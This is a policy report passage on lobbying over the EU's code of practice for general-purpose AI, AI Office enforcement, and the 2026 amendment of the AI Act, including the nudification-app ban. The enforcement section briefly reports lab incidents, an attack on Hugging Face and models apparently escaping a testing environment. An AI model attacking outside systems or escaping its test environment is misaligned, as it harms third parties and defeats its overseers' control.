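There were reasons to give developers more access than civil society. The Act allows developers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society may "support the process". Developers also know how their models work, and only they can sign the code. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank that works on AI safety, told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act didn't require the Commission to include civil society at all. These reasons don't explain why civil society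 had to wait until after the third draft for a workshop, or why the minutes went missing.

The two campaign groups also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. The lead firm, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and another member of the consortium, the think tank CEPS, had Google, Meta and Microsoft as paying corporate members. Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. This work could affect what the chairs noticed, though no one has shown that a summary was slanted.

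The groups took their complaint to the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, in June 2025 (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, 2025; Table.Media, *GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025). Anjinho later asked the Commission for clarity, but she can only make recommendations.

Access seems to have become more unequal towards the end. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* on 30 June that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access in the final stage of the work. By then the public had not seen a new draft for more than three months.

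### Discrimination, from the first draft to the final code

The most contested list in the code named the systemic risks that every developer of a top model would have to assess. The first two drafts listed large-scale discrimination alongside dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A model used by thousands of employers or banks could, for instance, disadvantage the same ethnic group at all of them.

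| Version | Status of large-scale discrimination | What outsiders asked for next |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | On the list of systemic risks | |
| Second draft, December 2024 | On the list, as "large-scale, illegal discrimination" | Google and Microsoft: make it optional |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Optional: one of several other risks for "potential consideration" | Civil society groups and MEPs: make it compulsory again |
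| Final code, July 2025 | Developers must consider it, then decide whether it is a systemic risk of their model | |

Google and Microsoft asked for the change in confidential papers sent to national governments. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained both papers and found that they made the request in identical wording. The chairs made the change in the next draft, under which developers would have to assess discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

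This is good evidence of lobbying but only moderate evidence of influence, because the chairs had a legal reason to make the same change. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. Small, old models discriminate too, so a lawyer could conclude that discrimination doesn't fit the definition, however serious it is. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) called this interpretation too narrow and pointed out that the Act's introductory recitals explicitly mention harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. Recitals aren't binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret laws, and these make it hard to believe that legislators meant to leave discrimination out.

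Opponents of the third draft responded quickly. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed "great concern" to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology. They told her to reject, if necessary, any code that failed to protect society from systemic risks to fundamental rights and democracy (ANSA, 2025). In April, civil society participants sent a joint letter quoting the first International AI Safety Report, which counted biased outputs among the harms that were "already well established" (5Rights Foundation, 2025). Bengio, who chaired that report, was one of the drafters the signatories were trying to persuade.

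They got part of what they wanted. Under the final code, a developer first lists possible risks of five types, including risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. The developer then examines the nature and source of each risk and decides which are systemic. Systemic risks require tests, limits on acceptable risk and safeguards. The code specifies four systemic risks in advance, which need no such screening: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

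Suppose a developer's new model ranks job applicants with Turkish names lower. Under the third draft, the developer might never have looked for this bias. Under the final code, it has to consider the risk, but it could note that its three-year-old model does the same, conclude that the bias isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, and stop there. The AI Office could challenge that reasoning. The developer could not use the same reasoning to avoid assessing a cyberattack risk, because the code requires that assessment regardless.

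The change came after the joint letter and went in the direction the groups wanted. But MEPs had asked for much the same thing a month earlier, and the chairs consulted Parliament at every stage. A threat from legislators that the code might be illegal probably worried the Commission more than a letter from nonprofits did. Google and Microsoft did better overall, since the discrimination risk never returned to the compulsory list.

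### External evaluation and copyright

Groups concerned with catastrophic risk cared more about who would test the models. They wanted independent specialists to test them in addition to the developers, who have an incentive to judge their own products favourably. A representative of an AI governance nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the technology industry had also pushed back on this. The lobbying paper in the German register contains a more general complaint about "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules".

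Every draft of the code included outside evaluation of the riskiest models. The first called for independent experts to test them before release. In the third, developers committed to obtaining outside assessments of models with systemic risk before putting them on the market, unless the model was sufficiently safe. The final code keeps outside evaluation but has two exceptions. A developer can skip it if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been assessed, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. Few organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks, so the second exception might apply fairly often.

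Safety groups therefore kept most of this provision and did better than the sponsors of California's SB 53, which lost its mandatory audits two months later. It is less clear that the groups' lobbying was the reason, since Bengio had supported SB 1047, which included yearly outside audits, and hardly needed convincing. The groups may have helped most by giving the chairs public support for a measure that companies disliked.

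Writers and publishers had less success. The same nonprofit representative said the resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The second draft would have made developers carry out copyright checks on datasets they obtained from others. Google and Microsoft objected in their papers that this would "reverse the burden of proof". The third draft only required developers to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about such data, and the final code omits the measure. Because these changes followed the companies' objection, the evidence that companies weakened this part is stronger than it is for discrimination, where the definition in the Act gave the chairs a separate reason for the change.

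### Staying in or walking out

By the spring of 2025, civil society groups had to decide whether taking part was still worth it. Reporters Without Borders, which had raised concerns about deepfakes, propaganda and inaccurate information from AI models, walked out, but most of the others stayed. One anonymous participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that if the groups remained, the Commission could use their presence to "rubber stamp" the code, but if they left, the minimum requirements might fall further.

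Developers had the same choice and much more to gain from threatening to leave. A code that no major company signed would have been useless to the Commission. Meta's chief lobbyist said early on that Meta would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. Another civil society representative thought the drafters were trying to give companies "enough to get them to sign". The Commission could make a threat too, because the Act lets it impose common rules if a code fails. But it didn't have time to do so before August 2025, and the US government was already complaining. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reported that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission to push back against the code.

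A nonprofit cannot block the code by walking out, so leaving mainly brings it publicity. Reporters Without Borders doesn't seem to have lost much on its own subject by leaving, since the final code lists freedom of expression and information, along with non-discrimination, among its examples of possible risks. But others who stayed may have argued for that wording, and if every rights group had left in March, the chairs probably would not have reopened the list.

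### Who signed

Twenty-six companies signed the code at first, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any chapter.

Industry lobbyists were still unhappy. On the day the code came out, CCIA Europe's statement *AI Act* (2025) said that the code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers". The trade association represents several companies that signed three weeks later. These companies evidently found the burden acceptable, at least compared with proving compliance on their own. Some leading MEPs called the code a compromise that "retains core protections" despite intense lobbying.

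In January 2026 the signatories formed a taskforce, which gives them a regular place to discuss how to apply the code. Civil society groups have seats on the AI Act's advisory forum, but the forum covers much more than the code.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could not enforce them. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand information, access models, order companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million, far more than California's SB 53 allows for a violation.

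Detailed procedures for these powers came into force eight days later. According to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, they cover how developers must give evaluators access to a model, how the Commission appoints independent experts, and how companies can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before any fine. Outside specialists could therefore test a model for the regulator as well as for its developer.

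The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, who represents some of the developers, says officials had been very cooperative until then. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Writers had lost most of the argument over the code's copyright chapter, but the Commission was at least asking developers about the subject.

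OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July and Anthropic's break-ins were the Office's first difficult case. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act. The code calls for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, even if no one is hurt, so it was more likely than SB 53 to cover the attack.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article, reports that officials considered the two companies' voluntary documents insufficient and asked for more. Virkkunen said the requests dealt with "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". They covered external evaluation because it had stayed in the code, which both companies had signed. In November the Commission pressed them again, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the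 EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether it applies to models that escape a testing environment, and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that legal experts were doubtful about how far the powers reach. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which is when the attack on Hugging Face happened. The code may help the Commission because its measures apply over a model's full life cycle, and the Commission has said it will judge signatories mainly by whether they keep their commitments. But a company facing a large fine could argue that a voluntary code can't extend the law, and no court has ruled on that yet.

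The AI Office is also short of staff. Before the new powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission announced 38 more staff for the Office at the end of July. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), citing *The New York Times*, says the safety unit still had only about 40 people in late September. Axel Voss, a German MEP from the same party as the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

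The Office has given outsiders new ways to help by opening a complaint tool and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Companies that build products on someone else's model can lodge a formal complaint against its developer, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. An employer that discovered bias against Turkish names would not usually qualify, but the software firm that sold it the screening tool might. When enforcement began, the Commission listed "threats to fundamental rights" among the systemic risks the rules cover, so officials may be willing to question a developer that rules out discrimination as a risk too easily.

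Three safety groups, including Farrell's Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders in November to ask for full enforcement of the Act and the code, including fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers say about themselves, a weakness that the dispute over drafting had not resolved. They wanted the EU to be able to check developers' claims about computing power and test results independently. Uuk, who reported the letter, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has also campaigned for strict rules.

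The AI Office does not appear to have fined any developer under these rules as of early December 2026. The Commission expects to review the code at least every two years, so participants should be able to debate the list of risks again by summer 2027.

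## The 2026 amendment of the EU AI Act

Rights groups had won more in the AI Act itself than in the code of practice, where they failed to get discrimination onto the compulsory list of risks. In November 2025, before most of the Act applied, the European Commission proposed to delay and loosen parts of it. Groups that had spent years asking for stronger rules then had about eight months to defend the existing ones.

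### What rights groups had won and lost

The Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans a short list of AI uses. The Commission's 2021 draft already included bans on some social scoring and manipulation. Rights groups campaigned for more bans, and Parliament took up many of their demands. The final text also bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, and the mass scraping of photographs to build facial recognition databases.

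Parliament also added fundamental rights impact assessments, another of the groups' main demands. Before a public body uses a high-risk AI system, such as one that assesses benefit claims, it has to record who the system will affect, how it could harm them and how they can complain.

Civil society groups wanted a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places, but police can still use it in some cases, such as a search for a missing person. The Act doesn't cover AI used only for national security. Most private employers don't have to carry out a rights assessment, even though hiring software counts as high-risk.

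The most important defeat in 2026 was over who decides whether a system is high-risk. The Act lists sensitive uses, including hiring, education, credit and policing, and sets requirements for the data, documentation and human oversight of systems in those areas. But a company can exempt its own system if it concludes that the system does only a narrow or preparatory task. Rights groups expected companies to abuse this exemption. The Act's main safeguard was a requirement to register exempted systems in a public EU database, with a short summary of the company's reasons.

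### The case for delay

The Commission published the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, alongside a separate proposal to loosen data protection law. The Omnibus left the duties on general-purpose models largely unchanged and focused on high-risk systems. The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2026 for sensitive uses and from August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

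The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) attributes the need for a delay mostly to late preparation. The technical standards and much of the official guidance were not ready. Some countries had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules or the bodies that would certify products.

Missing standards are a problem for companies. The Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and presumes that a company complies if it follows an official standard. Without a standard, a small firm that sells CV-screening software has to guess what "appropriate" means, probably with the help of expensive lawyers, and may have to redo the work when the standard comes out.

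The Commission expected its changes to save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from Parliament's research service (Niestadt, 2026). The delay accounted for between €68 million and €204 million of the expected savings. More than half of the total would come from ending companies' duty to make sure their staff understood AI. There was no matching estimate of the harm to people whom the delayed rules would have protected.

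Support for the delay went beyond the technology industry. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, unions and other groups, backed it, and a researcher at the think tank CERRE called it reasonable. Small businesses that answered the Commission's call for evidence were less interested in changing the law and mostly wanted guidance and simpler ways to comply.

The main argument against the delay comes from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. Its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) says the Commission should have put its effort into guidance, resources and enforcement instead of reopening the law. That is a fair complaint about how the problem arose, but it would not have helped the CV-screening firm in August 2026.

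The delay also permanently exempts some systems. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final amending law, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly. The original Act had a similar exemption, but it now also covers high-risk systems launched during the extra 16 months. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting the duties. However, few software products stay unchanged for long, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

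### From proposal to law

Civil society groups first tried to prevent any amendment. In July 2025, 43 associations wrote to three commissioners asking them not to delay or reopen the Act, according to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*. Once the proposal was published, they had to argue over individual clauses. They never came close to stopping it, unlike the American groups that helped defeat a ban on state AI laws.

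The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026. Parliament adopted its own later that month by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*). Negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April but disagreed over products already covered by EU safety law (Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). They reached a provisional deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks (Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026)).

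Parliament approved the result on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The jump in abstentions suggests many members disliked the final deal but did not want to block it so close to the August deadline. The law came into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

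The table compares the Commission's proposal with the demands of rights, consumer and other civil society groups. Not every group endorsed every demand.

| Subject | Commission, November 2025 | Civil society groups | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for sensitive uses (due August 2026) | Start six months after standards or other support are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | No delay | Start on 2 December 2027 |
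| High-risk duties for AI in products (due August 2027) | Start 12 months after standards or other support are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | No delay | Start on 2 August 2028 |
| Registration of systems that companies exempt | Abolish | Keep | Kept, with less information |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Governments promote it; companies have no general duty | Keep companies' duty | Companies must support it but need not guarantee any level |
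| Sensitive personal data used to detect bias | Allow for all AI systems, with safeguards | Do not extend to all systems; require strict necessity | Allowed for all systems where strictly necessary |
| Lighter rules for small firms | Extend to somewhat larger firms | Do not extend | Extended |
| AI in machinery | Stays under the Act | Preserve the Act's scope | Moved to machinery law |
| Sexual deepfakes | No ban | Ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

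The fixed dates are exactly those the trade association CCIA Europe had asked for. The match is weak evidence of its influence, because the Commission had already proposed the same dates as the latest possible deadlines. But fixing them removed any chance of an earlier start. If the standards had been ready in November 2026, the Commission's version would have protected job applicants starting around May 2027.

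Industry did not get everything it wanted. CCIA Europe asked for systems already on the market to have a year's grace period for marking AI-generated content, but legislators gave them four months. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) argued for settling the delay first and debating the Act's substance separately. Legislators instead settled both together. One substantive change the trade association wanted was to remove some rules on access to source code, but legislators left regulators' access in place.

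### How registration survived

Of the provisions the groups defended, registration was their clearest success. EDRi's *AI Omnibus* reports that 60 signatories asked legislators to keep it in February 2026. The Council and Parliament's committees both restored it the following month.

The signatories included independent public authorities as well as nonprofits. The EU's data protection authorities had already opposed the change in a formal opinion on 20 January, which legislators would have found hard to ignore. Keeping registration also meant giving up at most about €4 million in savings, even on the Commission's highest estimate. The rest of the savings came from the delay, the change to staff training and the lighter rules for mid-sized firms. There is therefore moderate evidence that outside objections saved registration, but little evidence that the nonprofits' letter made the difference.

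The success is also smaller than it looks, because the final law deletes two items from the registration form: the summary of why the company thinks its system isn't high-risk, and the list of countries where the system is on sale. A journalist can still find out that a company claims an exemption for a hiring tool, and on which legal ground, but not the company's reasoning. National authorities can request the full assessment.

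The amendment kept the rights assessments, with smaller changes. Public bodies can now reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment, and the AI Office must produce a questionnaire to make the work easier. Reuse could save public bodies some repetition, but it could also encourage them to copy text about privacy without considering discrimination any further.

Groups had less success on AI in products. In March, several business organisations argued that sectoral laws should govern AI in the products they already regulate. A coalition of consumer, healthcare and civil society organisations warned commissioners of a loophole in the Act's scope (MLex's *EU AI simplification package risks 'loophole' in AI Act scope*). The compromise exempted only machinery from the Act's main requirements, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to machinery law by August 2028. It must also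 decide by August 2027 where other product laws protect people well enough to replace parts of the Act.

### The ban on nudification apps

The Commission's proposal did not mention nudification apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs. Early in 2026, a scandal broke over sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. By late February, Spain was pressing other governments for a ban. Slovenia supported Spain in comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026), but warned against duplicating existing laws. The Council included a ban in its position on 13 March, and Parliament's committees did the same five days later.

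Each institution could therefore claim credit for the ban. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal and one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, called it "a key part of the Parliament's mandate" in Parliament's announcement of the May deal. Spain's role is the easiest to put a date on, but the comments don't show whether Spanish officials or members of Parliament had the idea first.

The scandal very probably explains the timing, since the November proposal contained no ban and both institutions wanted one by mid-March. But the legal gap already existed. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), existing EU law mainly dealt with how such images spread on platforms, rather than with making them. A bill to amend the AI Act was also already before both institutions when the scandal broke, and a separate law would probably have taken years. Groups that had opposed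 reopening the Act therefore got the ban partly because it was reopened.

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decisions, strongly supported the ban, but its paper came out in April, too late to have put the ban on the agenda. AlgorithmWatch also asked legislators to make systems request consent before depicting real people. The final law's recitals call for a reliable way to collect and prove consent, but only in systems intended to make intimate images. The Council's March text had already made the ban depend on explicit consent, so the recitals are weak evidence of AlgorithmWatch's influence. EDRi complained that legislators had added the new prohibitions "in a very rushed way".

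The ban covers realistic intimate images, video and audio of identifiable people who have not consented, as well as child sexual abuse material. A company breaks the ban if it intends its system to make such material, or if the system foreseeably and repeatedly produces it without significant technical modification and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. An image generator with no filter that makes realistic nude images of a classmate on request would be illegal even if the company sold it for making holiday cards. A user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

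The ban covers images of adults only if they show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, which leaves out some degrading images. For example, a tool that puts a stranger in a bikini without her consent does not break this rule, though it may break others.

Companies that break the ban face the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The amendment also makes the AI Office responsible for systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models and for systems inside the largest online platforms, so it would normally handle a case like Grok's. The Commission estimated that these duties, as it first proposed them, would need 53 staff, 15 of them moved from other work. The remaining 38 match the number of new posts it announced in July. The ban has applied only since 2 December 2026, so it is too early to say how strictly the Office will enforce it.

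### Complaints about the procedure

Critics also objected to how the Commission had prepared the proposal. In October 2025, EDRi (2025) criticised extremely short consultations and "reality checks" aimed at industry. "Reality checks" is the Commission's term for meetings where people who have to apply a law describe the problems they have had.

The Commission answered that it had consulted widely. Three consultations in spring 2025 drew 718 responses, a call for evidence that autumn drew another 513, and a survey of small businesses drew 106. These figures show that nonprofits could submit their views, but not that they had as much time with officials as companies did. The call for evidence closed on 14 October, only five weeks before the Commission published a complex bill.

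Amnesty International's *Open Letter* called the process "procedurally deeply flawed", partly because the Commission had not assessed the proposal's impact. The Commission replied that the changes were "technical in nature" and that there were no policy options worth comparing. Niestadt notes that the Commission's own guidelines require an assessment when it has a choice between options. The Commission's explanation looks weak in hindsight, because the Council and Parliament soon found several options. They replaced flexible dates with fixed ones, restored registration and wrote a different duty on staff training.

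The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared several other proposals, including an earlier omnibus on companies' sustainability duties. The complainants, all civil society organisations, said that reality checks usually included only company representatives. The Commission promised that in future it would record and publish its reasons for skipping steps, and named calls for evidence as its main way of consulting people on urgent proposals. The decision did not cover the AI proposal, for which the Commission had at least held a call for evidence.

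The Act was supposed to give outsiders a more regular way to advise the Commission, through an advisory forum with members from industry, civil society and research. The 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) complained in July that the forum did not exist. Applications to join closed that September. Seven months later, 30 organisations and five researchers wrote to the head of the AI Office because nobody had announced the members or a first meeting, according to Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* (2026). They said the Office had not given them enough information despite several requests.

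By then the Council and Parliament had both settled their positions, so the forum had missed its best chance to advise on the amendment. Nonprofits might not have prevailed there, since industry also has seats. But the signatories pointed out that without the forum, influence depended more on contacts in Brussels, which groups representing disabled people or migrants often lack.

### Strategy and money

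The European AI & Society Fund's *Standing up for safeguards* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the groups organised. The Fund pools money from foundations and gives it to nonprofits that work on AI. It wrote this briefing in March 2026, with help from EDRi and the Ada Lovelace Institute, to persuade other funders to contribute. The briefing therefore presents the view of the campaign's funders, who had reason to emphasise both the threat and the early successes.

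According to the Fund, a small number of groups had to analyse 300 pages of technical proposals on AI and data quickly. They looked for allies among national governments, since the Council also had to agree, and joined environmental and labour groups fighting cuts to other EU laws. The wider alliance's size, 470 organisations, probably helped to attract attention, but an environmental group that signs a letter against deregulation is unlikely to have a view on what a company should enter in an AI database.

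The Fund correctly predicted that registration would survive in a looser form. Its warning that lighter rules for mid-sized companies would leave safeguards "meaningless in practice" looks exaggerated. The final law gives these companies simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines, but they must still meet the requirements for high-risk systems. The Fund also conceded that there was a legitimate case for simplifying EU technology law, which campaigners' open letters seldom did.

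Since 2020 the Fund has awarded €13.6 million from 20 funders to groups in 27 countries, or roughly €2.5 million a year. The digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, according to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026). That is about 60 times as much, but the comparison is loose because the industry's figure covers every digital subject, while the Fund is only one source of money for nonprofits and pays for more than lobbying.

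The two campaign groups also compared the Commission's proposals with companies' lobbying papers and found that many of the proposals resembled the companies' requests. Much of their evidence concerns the separate data protection proposal, and on automated decisions they concluded that insurers had more influence than technology companies. For the AI Act, the simplest evidence of industry influence is that businesses asked for a delay in the autumn of 2025 and the Commission proposed one weeks later. However, the standards were late, so officials might well have proposed a delay anyway.

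Defending old rules also kept groups from developing proposals of their own, according to the Fund. That defensive work isn't over. The Commission plans to finish a wider review of EU digital law in the first quarter of 2027, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*. The new dates for the high-risk rules no longer depend on the standards, but if the standards are late again, companies will have the same argument for another amendment as in 2025.
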